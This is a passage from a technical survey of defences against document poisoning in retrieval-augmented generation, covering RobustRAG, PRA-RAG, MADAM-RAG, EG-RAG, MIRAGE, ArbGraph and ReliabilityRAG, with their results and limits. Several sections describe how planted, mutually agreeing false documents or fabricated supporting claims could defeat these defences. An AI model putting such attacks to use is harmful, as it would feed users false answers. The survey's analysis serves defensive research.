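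For keywords, the calculation sorts the words in the genuine answers into those that already reach the threshold, those that would reach it with up to $k'$ more mentions, and those that would still fall short. The attacker controls only whether the second group, the borderline words, appear. Xiang and colleagues try every combination of these words, have the model answer from each resulting keyword list, and take the worst score. If there are more than 15 borderline words, they record a score of zero instead.

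This reasoning requires $\mu$ to be greater than $k'$, since otherwise the planted documents can push a completely new word past the threshold. The published algorithm doesn't check this condition and draws borderline words only from the genuine answers. It could therefore certify a question for which a planted name would reach the final prompt, and it is unclear whether the reported scores include any such questions.

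Decoding aggregation applies a similar test to each token. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two highest totals from the genuine documents. If $A - B > \eta + k'$, the attacker cannot change the token. If the lead is smaller, the attacker may be able to switch the output to the token the model would choose without documents, and the calculation covers both continuations. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\eta = 0$, so certification fails unless the lead exceeds $k'$ at every token.

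The calculation requires the correct answer and a retrieved set known to be clean, so researchers can use it to evaluate a system, but an operator cannot use it to check whether the answer to a live question is safe. The guarantee also depends on the assumed $k'$. In the main PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all of the retrieved documents were planted, and no certificate of this kind covers that case.

### RobustRAG's results

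Xiang and colleagues tested 2023-generation models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5) on 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten Google Search results per question and one planted document. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, keyword aggregation with Mistral-7B had 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy, while ordinary RAG had 69% accuracy without an attack and no certified accuracy. On Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, keyword aggregation had 56% accuracy without an attack (57% for ordinary RAG) and 31% certified accuracy.

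Certified accuracy was much higher on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where Mistral-7B with majority voting answered 81% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 71%. Much of the gap on open questions therefore seems to come from the difficulty of combining free-text answers. When Xiang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG's attack on the open questions, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation still answered 72% correctly. If the certificate is sound, accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the certified 38% and this 72%.

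The paper's headline reduction in attack success, from over 90% to about 10%, is for prompt injection attacks. For planted false statements on RealtimeQA, keyword aggregation reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 15% with Mistral-7B and from 76% to 11% with Llama-2-7B. The certified scores fall if the attacker can rewrite genuine documents as well as add new ones, and certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was then 28% with Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation.

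RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It makes many more calls to the model, but each call processes only one document and the calls can run in parallel.

### PRA-RAG

PRA-RAG combines the documents before the model answers, so it needs only one answer from the model. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, start from the observation that if few documents are planted, most small subsets of the retrieved set contain none of them. The method looks for a subset that is typical of the majority:

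1. It forms every subset of $b$ documents from the $k$ retrieved. The main tests use $k = 8$ and $b = 3$, which gives 56 subsets. If there are more than 200 subsets, it takes a random sample of 200.
2. It joins the embeddings of the documents in each subset end to end, producing one long vector per subset.
3. For each subset, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the subsets lie, and selects the subset for which this angle is smallest.
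4. It averages the embeddings of the documents in the selected subset $s^*$, giving more weight to those closer to the question:

$$x^* = \frac{\sum_{d \in s^*} \mathrm{Sim}(d, Q)\, f(d)}{\sum_{d \in s^*} \mathrm{Sim}(d, Q)}$$

Here $f(d)$ is the embedding of document $d$. The language model receives $x^*$ in place of the documents' text. For models available only through a commercial interface, Llama 3 8B first converts $x^*$ back into text.

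The method assumes that subsets without planted documents form a majority:

$$\binom{k-k'}{b} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{b}$$

With $k = 8$ and $b = 3$, one planted document leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, which meets the condition. Two planted documents leave only 20, which is too few. The guarantee in the main tests therefore holds against one planted document in eight, while a majority vote over eight clear answers would tolerate three.

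Tan and colleagues also prove a bound on the angle by which planted documents can move the embedding $x^*$, but this does not guarantee that the answer stays correct. The bound is also loose, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna-7B for PoisonedRAG's attack on Natural Questions. Two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound of 100 degrees allows an embedding with no resemblance to the original.

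Even when most subsets are clean, the method may not select a clean one. In the main text, Tan and colleagues write that they do not assume strict separation between clean and poisoned documents. In an appendix, however, they assume that most clean subsets lie close together and that every subset with a planted document lies outside that region. They add that without such a margin, no geometric method could guarantee a clean selection. An attacker could try to break this assumption by writing documents with embeddings close to those of genuine ones.

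The measured results are better than the guarantee. The table gives percentages for Mistral-7B with eight retrieved documents. In the attacked condition, one of the eight is planted using PoisonedRAG's method.

| Defence | Natural Questions: accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
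| None | 61 | 26 | 46 | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67 | 66 | 9 | 57 | 56 | 24 |
| TrustRAG | 65 | 62 | 3 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 | 49 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG has the lowest attack success rate on both datasets. But on HotpotQA, about 60% of its responses under attack were neither correct nor the attacker's answer, compared with about 20% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues also report two different figures for its HotpotQA accuracy without an attack, 49% in one table and 38% in another. Its clearest advantage is speed. In their tests on Natural Questions, it took 6.0 seconds per question, compared with 27.0 for RobustRAG.

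In another test, Tan and colleagues retrieved 20 documents, four of them planted. Only 560 of the 1,140 possible three-document subsets contain no planted document, just short of a majority, and the share is smaller for larger subsets. The attack success rate stayed at 3% or below in every configuration. PRA-RAG can evidently work where its guarantee doesn't apply, at least against planted documents that weren't written with PRA-RAG in mind.

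### Debate between agents: MADAM-RAG

RobustRAG and PRA-RAG both favour whatever most documents have in common. This works poorly for ambiguous questions, which can have several correct answers with unequal support. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. A single document about the scientist should not be treated as an attack.

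*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* proposes MADAM-RAG for such cases. It gives each document $d_i$ to an agent $\mathcal{L}_i$, a separate copy of the same language model. In the first round, each agent answers question $q$ from its own document. An aggregator, another call to the language model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer $y$ with an explanation $e$. In later rounds, each agent sees the aggregator's last output beside its own document and can defend or revise its answer:

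$$r_i^{(t)} = \mathcal{L}_i\big(q, d_i, y^{(t-1)}, e^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds in the main tests. The aggregator then writes the final response, which can include several answers if they refer to different people or things.

The agents are isolated from each other only in the first round. From the second round on, a planted document can influence the other agents through the aggregator's summary. The aggregator also has no fixed limit on how much weight it gives one agent, whereas in RobustRAG one document adds at most one to a keyword's count. In the paper's example, a third document gives Jordan's birth year as 1998, and its agent cannot justify this when challenged. An attacker could include a better justification in the planted text, and the procedure does not guarantee that the aggregator would reject it.

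The main tests count a response as correct only if it contains every right answer and none of the wrong ones. On FaithEval, where some documents contain small factual alterations, Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.3% with all documents in one prompt, 37.1% with AstuteRAG and 43.1% with MADAM-RAG. Using the aggregator instead of simply joining the agents' responses added 19 points, and the extra rounds of debate added 5.3 points. Other papers report different scores for MADAM-RAG. On RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions that mixes ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant documents, MADAM-RAG improved the score only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

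Another experiment is closer to coordinated poisoning. The researchers took 200 questions with two correct answers, each answer supported by one document, and added one to three documents promoting a false alternative. The scores of ordinary RAG and AstuteRAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell as the number of false documents grew, but remained the highest of the three.

### Information lost by combining free text

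Voting on free text requires deciding which differences between answers matter. RobustRAG's keyword list omits verbs and words such as "not", so the response "Sam Altman, not Tim Cook, is the CEO" yields both names without the relation between them. A threshold can also remove a correct answer that only one document contains. If nine documents name a former chief executive and one reports the new appointment, keyword aggregation drops the new name just as it would drop a planted one.

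The loss is larger for long answers. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) call the information loss in RobustRAG's voting significant. They propose a rival defence, but three of them also worked on RobustRAG. They retested keyword aggregation with newer models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten documents without an attack, ordinary RAG averaged 81 out of 100 and RobustRAG 61.2, as graded by another language model. On short questions from Natural Questions, RobustRAG reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 60.4%. RobustRAG still protected the newer model against attack. With a prompt injection in the tenth document, the biography score was 9.8 for ordinary RAG and 61.4 for RobustRAG.

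### Questions that need more than one document

Isolation has a more basic problem when the answer is spread across documents. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) gives the example of finding the Greyhound bus terminal in the city where the musician behind *Darlings* started his band. One passage identifies *Darlings* as an album by Kevin Drew, another identifies Toronto as the city where he formed Broken Social Scene, and a third names the city's bus terminal. A model given only one of these passages cannot connect the question to the terminal.

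The same problem arises with "In which city was the CEO of OpenAI born?" Suppose one genuine document names Altman as CEO and another gives his birthplace without mentioning his job. Given either document alone, the model should respond "I don't know" unless it fills in the missing fact from memory. But an attacker can put a complete false answer in one document by writing that OpenAI's CEO, Tim Cook, was born in Mobile, Alabama. If that is the only document to yield an answer, then $n = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, and the false answer passes RobustRAG's threshold with no competing answer. Isolation can therefore favour the attacker on multi-hop questions, because a planted document can contain every step of the answer even when the genuine evidence is split across documents.

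RobustRAG can put several documents in each group before isolating the groups, which lets the model combine facts within a group, but larger groups leave fewer votes. If an answer needs two of ten documents, and they are equally likely to be at any rank, groups of two would bring them together one time in nine. Groups of five would do so four times in nine, but would leave only two votes, and one planted document could corrupt one of them. PRA-RAG's subsets also rarely contain both necessary documents. With eight documents and subsets of three, only six of the 56 subsets contain a given pair, and the method selects a subset for being typical, whether or not it contains the facts that complete the answer. MADAM-RAG can pass a missing fact from one agent to another after the first round, but it can also pass on a false fact.

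The published measurements do not settle how much accuracy this approach loses on questions that require several documents. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one document can answer. Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require two documents. Without an attack, it scored 57% with Mistral-7B and 44% with Vicuna-7B, while ordinary RAG scored 55% with each model. The Vicuna result is weak evidence of a multi-hop problem because RobustRAG lost even more on Natural Questions with that model (48% against 67%). The Mistral result could have arisen because some of the facts were in the model's training data, because one document was enough for some questions, or because the final prompt combined useful keywords from different documents.

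Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a multi-hop question into questions that can each be answered from one document, and applying RobustRAG to each. For example, the system would first ask who runs OpenAI, and then where that person was born. Splitting also helps the retriever, which otherwise ranks passages by their similarity to the full question. *DeFT-RAG* reports that on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, ordinary RAG retrieved all the necessary passages for only 7% of questions that required three facts.

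Each step then needs its own protection. If RobustRAG could certify 38% of single questions, as on RealtimeQA, and success at each step were independent, it could certify about 14% of two-step questions. The second vote also can't reveal an error in the first. If the system has wrongly accepted Tim Cook as the CEO, the vote on his birthplace will be unanimous. To catch the error, the system has to record which evidence supports or contradicts the claim about the CEO, and which later claims depend on it. A tally of separate answers doesn't store these connections, which evidence graphs and reasoning chains are meant to represent explicitly.

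## Graphs of sentences that support or contradict each other

The nodes of an evidence graph are pieces of the retrieved text, and its edges mark which pieces support or contradict each other. Some systems use whole documents as nodes. EG-RAG, MIRAGE and ArbGraph use sentences or single claims, since a document can be right about some facts and wrong about others. All three build the graph before the language model answers.

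### Origins in fact verification

The idea comes from fact verification, which checks written claims against a trusted body of text. *FEVER* (2018) introduced a widely used dataset of 185,445 claims, according to *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese dataset modelled on *FEVER*. A system has to find relevant sentences in Wikipedia and label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The best of the first systems had an accuracy of 31.87%.

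Some claims need more than one sentence of evidence. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2019), in *GEAR*, give the example "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, another describes that county as the most populous, and neither is enough alone. GEAR makes each retrieved sentence a node and connects every node to every other. A neural network represents sentence $j$ as a vector $h_j$, and each node then takes a weighted average of the vectors of all the nodes:

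$$h_i^{t} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{t-1}$$

The network learns during training how to set the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. After the last round of averaging, a classifier combines the vectors and chooses a label. GEAR scored 67.10% on FEVER's test set, where a label of supported or refuted counts as correct only if the system also finds a complete set of evidence for it. Most FEVER claims do not need a graph network, since *CFEVER* cites a finding that a single Wikipedia page is enough for 87% of them.

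GEAR's edges have no labels for support or contradiction. Such labels are hardly needed for fact verification, which checks an uncertain claim against trustworthy evidence. When RAG is under attack, the evidence itself is in doubt, so a defence needs edges that record which pieces of evidence agree and which conflict.

### EG-RAG

Hong, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *EG-RAG*, use an NLI model to label the edges and give the resulting graph to the language model as part of its prompt. The procedure has five steps:

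1. The system splits the retrieved documents into sentences and computes each sentence's relevance $r_i$, the cosine similarity between its embedding and the question's. It keeps the $K$ most relevant sentences overall ($K$ is between 1 and 3) and the most relevant sentence from each document.
2. For every pair of these key sentences, the NLI model estimates the probabilities of support, contradiction and neutrality. The most probable label becomes the label of the edge, and $p_{ij}$ is its probability.
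3. The edge receives the weight $w_{ij} = p_{ij}\, r_i\, r_j$.
4. The system takes one label at a time and groups the sentences that edges with that label connect, directly or through other sentences. It drops groups of one. The strength of a cluster $C$ is the sum of its edge weights, $\Phi(C) = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$.
5. The prompt contains the question, the documents, the representative sentence of each document and three lists of clusters, one for each label. It instructs the language model to output only the answer, in a fixed format that allows several answers.

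If two sentences have relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and the NLI model is 90% confident that one supports the other, the edge between them has weight 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. With ten documents and $K = 3$, the graph has at most 13 sentences and 78 pairs, so NLI takes little computation.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "When was Pluto reclassified as a dwarf planet?" and five retrieved documents. Two key sentences reporting that the International Astronomical Union demoted Pluto in 2006 form a support cluster. A third states that Pluto was long considered the ninth planet, and EG-RAG marks it as contradicting the first two. A fourth gives the length of Pluto's orbit and is neutral, and the fifth is about Mickey Mouse's dog. The model answers 2006.

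The contradiction in this example is doubtful. Pluto could have counted as the ninth planet for decades and still have lost that status in 2006, so a strict NLI model should label the pair neutral. Because the ninth-planet sentence conflicts with both of the others, the clustering rule also puts all three in one contradiction cluster, even though two of them agree. The cluster shows that the sentences conflict, but the language model still has to decide which side is right.

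EG-RAG also removes nothing, so a planted document stays in the prompt along with whatever the graph adds. The attacker also has some control over the graph. A planted sentence that closely matches the question has a high $r_i$, which raises the weight of all its edges. The strength of a support cluster grows faster than its size, because $m$ sentences that all agree have $m(m-1)/2$ edges between them.

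### EG-RAG's results

The table gives exact match scores with GPT-4o-mini. A response scores 1 if its set of answers is exactly the correct set, and 0 otherwise.

| Method | FaithEval, inconsistent documents | HotpotQA | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 5.82% | 17.67% | 3.00% |
| Ordinary RAG | 25.73% | 62.40% | 22.80% |
| AstuteRAG | 31.93% | 58.13% | 14.00% |
| MADAM-RAG | 39.33% | 65.73% | 32.40% |
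| EG-RAG without key sentences | 49.73% | 69.20% | 25.02% |
| EG-RAG | 55.53% | 72.27% | 28.20% |

EG-RAG also raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 31.93% to 67.20% on FaithEval and from 72.67% to 78.40% on HotpotQA.

The large gain on FaithEval is hard to interpret because researchers score this dataset in two ways. *Thomson* (2026) and *aiXamine* (2025) both describe the task in its 1,500 inconsistent items as reporting that the documents conflict, and *aiXamine* expects the word "conflict" as the output. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* instead treats each question as having one correct answer that the system should find despite the misinformation. Hong and colleagues do not specify which target they used. If they used the first, the test favours a prompt that lists contradictions and shows little about whether the model would choose the true answer. The 5.82%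 score without retrieval is weak evidence for the second, because a model with no documents has no conflict to report. The format instructions could also have contributed to the gain, since exact match penalises any extra words, and it is unclear whether ordinary RAG received the same instructions.

EG-RAG gains about ten points on HotpotQA, which tests multi-hop reasoning without an attack. The gain probably doesn't come from edges that link the steps of an answer, because the graph has no label for a sentence that supplies the next fact. Two facts that combine into an answer usually neither support nor contradict each other. For example, an NLI model should label "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" and a sentence giving Altman's birthplace as neutral, so the graph would put both in a neutral cluster, possibly beside irrelevant sentences.

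RAMDocs is the closest of the three datasets to a test of misinformation. On it, MADAM-RAG, which has agents debate each other, scored higher than EG-RAG with all three language models. The false documents in RAMDocs are real web texts with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one. Each question has at most two false documents and an average of 3.84 documents that support a correct answer. An attacker who can plant five documents would pose a harder problem than RAMDocs does.

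The quality of the edge labels also matters. When a prompted GPT-4o-mini replaced the dedicated NLI model for classifying pairs, the RAMDocs score fell from 28.20% to 23.60%. Hong and colleagues leave source reliability to future work, so a sentence from an anonymous page counts as much as one from an encyclopedia.

When two documents give conflicting years for the same event, EG-RAG puts them in separate clusters and lets the model output both, according to the paper's discussion. This suits an ambiguous question but would be a weakness under attack. If one of the years came from a planted document, the response would contain the attacker's answer, and the usual measure of attack success would count the attack as successful.

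### MIRAGE's claim graph

MIRAGE, the defence that Eletter and colleagues tested on their corrupted passages, uses its graph to delete claims and sometimes to reject the whole retrieved set. It is meant for long answers and builds the graph as follows:

1. The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim, up to 120 per question. It records which passage and which website each claim came from, along with the passage's retrieval score, rescaled so that the highest is 1.
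2. It compares two claims only if they come from different passages and share enough words. With $T(c)$ as the set of words in claim $c$, the requirement is

$$\frac{|T(c_i) \cap T(c_j)|}{\min(|T(c_i)|,\, |T(c_j)|)} \ge 0.62$$

3. An NLI model estimates the probabilities $p_{\text{entail}}$ and $p_{\text{contr}}$ that one claim supports or contradicts the other. The support weight of the edge is $w^{\text{supp}} = \max(0,\, 2p_{\text{entail}} - 1)$ and its contradiction weight is $w^{\text{contr}} = p_{\text{contr}}$. The larger weight determines the type of edge.
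4. For the eight claims with the highest retrieval scores, the system searches for counter-evidence. Each query consists of the claim followed by words such as "myth", "dispute" and "retraction", and returns up to three passages. If a passage contradicts the claim, the system adds a contradiction edge from the claim to itself, which counts against keeping it.

The word filter reduces the number of sentence pairs that the NLI model has to compare. In a sample of 30 questions with half of the passages corrupted, it passed on an average of 38 pairs out of 971. It can also miss a contradiction. "Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI" and "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" share five of their seven words, an overlap of 0.71, so the NLI model compares them. "Tim Cook now runs OpenAI" shares only one of its five words with the Altman sentence, an overlap of 0.2, so the filter drops the pair and the graph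 doesn't record the contradiction.

The NLI labels are imperfect too. Eletter and colleagues had two people label 150 pairs as supported or unsupported, and the NLI model matched their labels on 90.67%. It correctly labelled 96.5% of the supported pairs but only 71.4% of the unsupported ones, so it tends to err by marking unsupported pairs as supported.

The search for counter-evidence uses the same retriever that found the original passages, so it can also return any documents an attacker has added to the collection, including ones written to contradict a true claim.

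### Choosing which claims to keep

MIRAGE gives each claim a score:

$$s(c) = \log(1 + n(c)) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{trust}(c) + \beta \cdot \tilde{r}(c)$$

Here $n(c)$ is the number of claims that support $c$, $\mathrm{trust}(c)$ is a fixed rating for the type of website, and $\tilde{r}(c)$ is the rescaled retrieval score. Eletter and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ so that agreement matters most. One supporting claim adds 0.69, while moving from the least trusted sites (forums, rated 0.20) to the most trusted (encyclopedias, rated 0.90) adds 0.35. The ratings are based on simple text matches in the web address, and the rule for encyclopedias includes the string "wiki", which anyone can put in a domain name.

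The system then looks for the set of claims $S$ that maximises

$$F(S) = \sum_{a \in S} s(a) + \sum_{ab \in E_S} \big(w_{ab}^{\text{supp}} - w_{ab}^{\text{contr}}\big)$$

where $E_S$ is the set of edges that begin and end at claims in $S$. Each claim in the set contributes its own score, each supporting pair adds to the total and each contradicting pair subtracts from it. Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large graphs, so MIRAGE starts with all the claims and removes them one at a time as long as removal increases $F$. Eletter and colleagues call the result the defended set.

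A small example shows how the objective behaves. Assume natural logarithms, give every support and contradiction a weight of 0.9, and leave out the trust and rank terms. Two true claims name Altman as CEO and one false claim names Cook. Each true claim has one supporter and scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$, while the false one has none and scores $\ln 1 = 0$. Keeping the true pair gives

$$F = 2\ln 2 + 0.9 = 2.29$$

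Keeping all three claims gives only 0.49, because the false claim contradicts both of the others. MIRAGE drops it. Now suppose there are three false claims, all naming Cook. Each has two supporters and scores $\ln 3 = 1.10$, and the three pairs among them all agree:

$$F = 3\ln 3 + 3 \times 0.9 = 6.00$$

The table adds a case in which the three false claims name three different people.

| Claims in the graph | $F$, all kept | $F$, true claims only | $F$, false claims only | Best set |
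|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 true, 1 false | 0.49 | 2.29 | 0.00 | True pair |
| 2 true, 3 false that disagree with each other | −5.81 | 2.29 | −2.70 | True pair |
| 2 true, 3 false that agree | 2.88 | 2.29 | 6.00 | False three |

In the last case, the greedy procedure removes the true claims. Dropping one raises $F$ from 2.88 to 3.99, and dropping the other raises it to 6.00. Including trust and rank, which the example leaves out, could not reverse this. They add at most 0.75 per claim, which would bring the true pair to 3.79, still below 6.00. With two claims on each side, $F$ is tied at 2.29, and trust and rank would determine which side is kept.

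The objective also keeps claims with no edges, because a claim's own score is never negative. MIRAGE removes a claim only if something contradicts it, so an invented detail that no other passage mentions stays in the defended set.

### The gate and the fallback to parametric answering

Before using the defended set, MIRAGE checks it as a whole. Let $E^{\text{supp}}$ and $E^{\text{contr}}$ be the numbers of supporting and contradicting edges that remain, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The contradiction ratio is

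$$r_{\text{contr}} = \frac{E^{\text{contr}}}{E^{\text{supp}} + E^{\text{contr}} + \varepsilon}$$

and the source diversity $d_{\text{src}}$ is the number of different website domains among the claims. The gate opens if $r_{\text{contr}} \le 0.98$ and $d_{\text{src}} \ge 2$. The language model then receives the defended claims in a numbered list of "verified claims", with their scores and domains, and the instruction to add no unverified facts.

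If either condition fails, the system discards everything it retrieved, and the model answers from parametric knowledge. The prompt instructs it to be explicit about uncertainty, avoid speculation and describe what it would need to verify the answer. This fallback limits the damage from a bad retrieved set to the loss of retrieval, which matters most on subjects where the model's parametric knowledge is weak.

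The limit of 0.98 is very permissive. A set with 49 contradictions and one supporting edge would pass. A set with no edges would also pass, because its ratio is zero, although Eletter and colleagues describe MIRAGE as tending to block retrieval when the graph is sparse. In the example, the three agreeing false claims have no contradictions left among them once MIRAGE has deleted the true pair. If they appear on two domains, the gate opens, and the model receives a list of verified claims that are all false, without the two true claims that ordinary RAG would have included.

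### What MIRAGE's tests measured

Eletter and colleagues compared clean sets of retrieved passages with sets in which half or all of the passages were corrupted. Their gate opened for 87.2% of the clean sets, 48.6% of the half-corrupted sets and none of the fully corrupted sets. The next table gives the factuality of GPT-4o-mini's long answers, averaged over four datasets. It includes results for versions of MIRAGE with parts removed. Without retrieval, the model scored 75.88%.

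| System | Half of the passages polluted | All passages polluted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53.88% | 39.87% |
| MIRAGE without the gate's checks | 69.61% | 47.65% |
| MIRAGE without the source diversity check | 71.31% | 57.31% |
| MIRAGE without the contradiction check | 70.11% | 74.18% |
| MIRAGE without counter-evidence | 71.04% | 74.05% |
| MIRAGE | 83.43% | 78.00% |

Results with the other four language models were similar. GPT-5-mini, for instance, improved from 54.40% to 80.52% with half the passages polluted and from 37.69% to 73.70% with all of them polluted.

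Under full pollution, the score recovered to 78.00% because the gate blocked every fully polluted set of documents and the model answered from its parametric knowledge. This exceeds the 75.88% without retrieval because the fallback prompt is more cautious, and Eletter and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a benefit from evidence. Deleting claims alone raised the score only from 39.87% to 47.65%. In a sample of 30 questions, MIRAGE kept about 41 of 51 claims even when every passage was corrupted.

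The fallback still did better than the three rival defences tested. On the LongFact dataset with every passage polluted, GPT-4o-mini scored 88.93% with MIRAGE, 74.87% with AstuteRAG, 49.01% with TrustRAG and 43.14% with RobustRAG. Without any retrieval it scored 86.90%, so discarding the documents would have worked better than using any of the other three defences. The drawback of discarding them is clearer on a dataset of biographies, where GPT-4o-mini scored 84.53% with ordinary RAG and clean passages but 61.87% when MIRAGE fell back on the model's memory.

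The results on half-polluted retrieval are better evidence that the graph helps. MIRAGE scored 83.43%, well above the model's score from memory, so the claims it kept must have helped. But the gate rejected about half of these sets too, so the score mixes answers based on those claims with answers from memory.

It is unclear why the source diversity check is so important under full pollution. The corrupted passages are rewritten versions of the clean ones, so they should come from just as many websites, and 41 surviving claims are unlikely to share a single domain. The rewritten passages may have lost their web addresses. The prompt that produced them forbids URLs in the text, and MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to one domain called "unknown". If so, the gate rejected the polluted sets because of missing addresses, not because of their content. Eletter and colleagues do not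 report the rewritten passages' domains. Real planted pages would have ordinary addresses, and an attacker could publish them on two sites.

### Independent errors and repeated ones

Eletter and colleagues built their test data in a way that favours MIRAGE's assumption that false claims contradict each other. According to the appendix, GPT-4o-mini received one passage at a time, with the question and a type of corruption, and rewrote the passage to contain at least one factual error. It was not told to repeat an error from another passage. One rewritten passage might move the signing of the United Nations Charter from 1945 to 1950, while another might keep the year but change the city.

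Independent corruption of this kind resembles the middle row of the $F(S)$ table. Other claims rarely support the false ones, which contradict each other as well as the true claims, so MIRAGE can detect the inconsistency. Eletter and colleagues also fitted the gate's thresholds to this kind of corruption by searching for the values that worked best on held-out questions from the same datasets. PoisonedRAG's planted documents belong in the bottom row, since they all support the same wrong answer.

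Eletter and colleagues list as a limitation of MIRAGE that coordinated misinformation "repeated across sources may also appear trustworthy", and they leave the problem to future work. They did not test an attack in which the false passages agree, so the 0% pass rate for fully polluted sets applies only to independent errors. The worked example suggests that a coordinated set could pass easily.

### ArbGraph: judging one conflict at a time

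MIRAGE resolves a conflict mostly by counting the support for each side. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model examine the most important conflicts one at a time, along with the supporting evidence for each side.

A language model first splits the documents into atomic claims, each stating one fact. For example, a sentence giving Tesla's founding year and headquarters city becomes two claims, so that a dispute about one does not affect the other. The system then merges claims that have similar embeddings and agree on the key entities and details, and lists all the sources for each merged claim. Without merging, Niu and colleagues argue, a system could count repeated wording from one source as independent confirmation. MIRAGE has no equivalent step, so a sentence copied onto three websites can count as three claims that support each other.

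After dropping claims that have little similarity to the question, ArbGraph pairs up the claims with similar embeddings and has a language model label each pair as support, contradiction or neutral. It keeps every contradiction it is confident about and the 60 support edges between the most similar claims. Each claim $i$ has a credibility $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which the system stores as $s_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$. Arbitration then proceeds in rounds:

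1. The system finds the contradictions in which both claims still have a credibility above 0.3, and computes an intensity for each:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{p_i + p_j}{1 + |p_i - p_j|}$$

2. It selects the three most intense conflicts. These tend to be the ones in which both claims are credible and neither is far ahead.
3. For each conflict, a language model called the arbitrator reads the two claims and the claims that support either of them. It names a winner and a loser, and also reports whether the evidence is sufficient for a decision.
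4. If the evidence is sufficient, the winner's $s$ rises by 0.8 and the loser's falls by 0.8. Otherwise nothing changes.

After the last round, the claims with a credibility of at least 0.3 go to the model that writes the answer.

Suppose the claims about Altman and Cook both start with a credibility of 0.5 ($s = 0$). (Niu and colleagues do not give the starting values.) The intensity of the conflict is 1. If the arbitrator favours the Altman claim, its credibility rises to 0.69 and that of the Cook claim falls to 0.31, just high enough for the claim to be kept. The intensity drops to 0.72, so other conflicts may now take priority. A second decision against the Cook claim would reduce its credibility to 0.17 and remove it. A single mistake by the arbitrator therefore does not remove a true claim that starts at 0.5, but removing a false one also takes two decisions against it.

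Judging each conflict separately can also show that two claims are compatible. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the question is about how the United States is related to the East Asia Summit. One document says the country joined in 2011, another mentions that a president skipped the 2017 meeting, and a third is about the Emergency Alert System, which has the same initials. Ordinary RAG answered that the United States was not a member. ArbGraph discarded the claim about the alert system and separated membership from attendance, and the model then answered correctly.

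On LongFact, using the language model Qwen3-4B, answers contained 63.5% of the reference facts with ordinary RAG and 83.3% with ArbGraph. The best competing method, which searches over many possible lines of reasoning, reached 79.2%. ArbGraph reached 66.1% without the graph and 72.2% with one round of arbitration instead of several. On the RAGChecker benchmark, the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved evidence supported rose from 32.2% to 53.8%. Niu and colleagues also checked the components by hand and found that the relation labels were correct for about 96% of 200 pairs and the arbitrator was correct in 48 of 50 cases.

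Merging similar claims should reduce the advantage of an attacker who writes the same falsehood five times, since the five copies become one node. But it also merges five genuine reports into one node, and the credibility updates don't account for how many sources a claim has. The outcome then depends on the supporting claims that the arbitrator reads. An attacker can supply these by writing that Cook resigned from Apple, that OpenAI's board voted to appoint him and that he took over on a particular date. Because these claims differ, they remain separate nodes and can all support the false claim. Niu and colleagues retrieved five Wikipedia documents per question and added no planted documents, so the arbitrator's 96% accuracy was measured on conflicts that nobody wrote to deceive it.

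## Choosing a consistent set of documents from a contradiction graph

ArbGraph has a language model settle each conflict, so nobody can calculate in advance how many planted documents it would withstand. A contradiction graph makes such calculations possible because it is coarser. Its nodes are whole documents, and an edge joins two documents whose answers to the question contradict each other. Deciding which documents to trust then becomes a standard graph problem. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. RADAR also records agreement between documents, and divides them into a kept group and a discarded group so that the total penalty is as low as possible.

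### ReliabilityRAG

Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG for web search, where a search engine returns documents in order from $x_1$ at the top to $x_k$ at the bottom. The defence has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone, as in RobustRAG. The system drops any document for which the model responds "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the system draws an edge between the two documents.
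3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no edge between any two of them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it compares their ranks in order and takes the set with the higher-ranked documents, so {1, 2, 3} wins over {1, 2, 5}.
4. The language model receives the question with the full text of the selected documents and writes the answer.

The search takes exponential time in the worst case, but 20 documents have only about a million subsets, and a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

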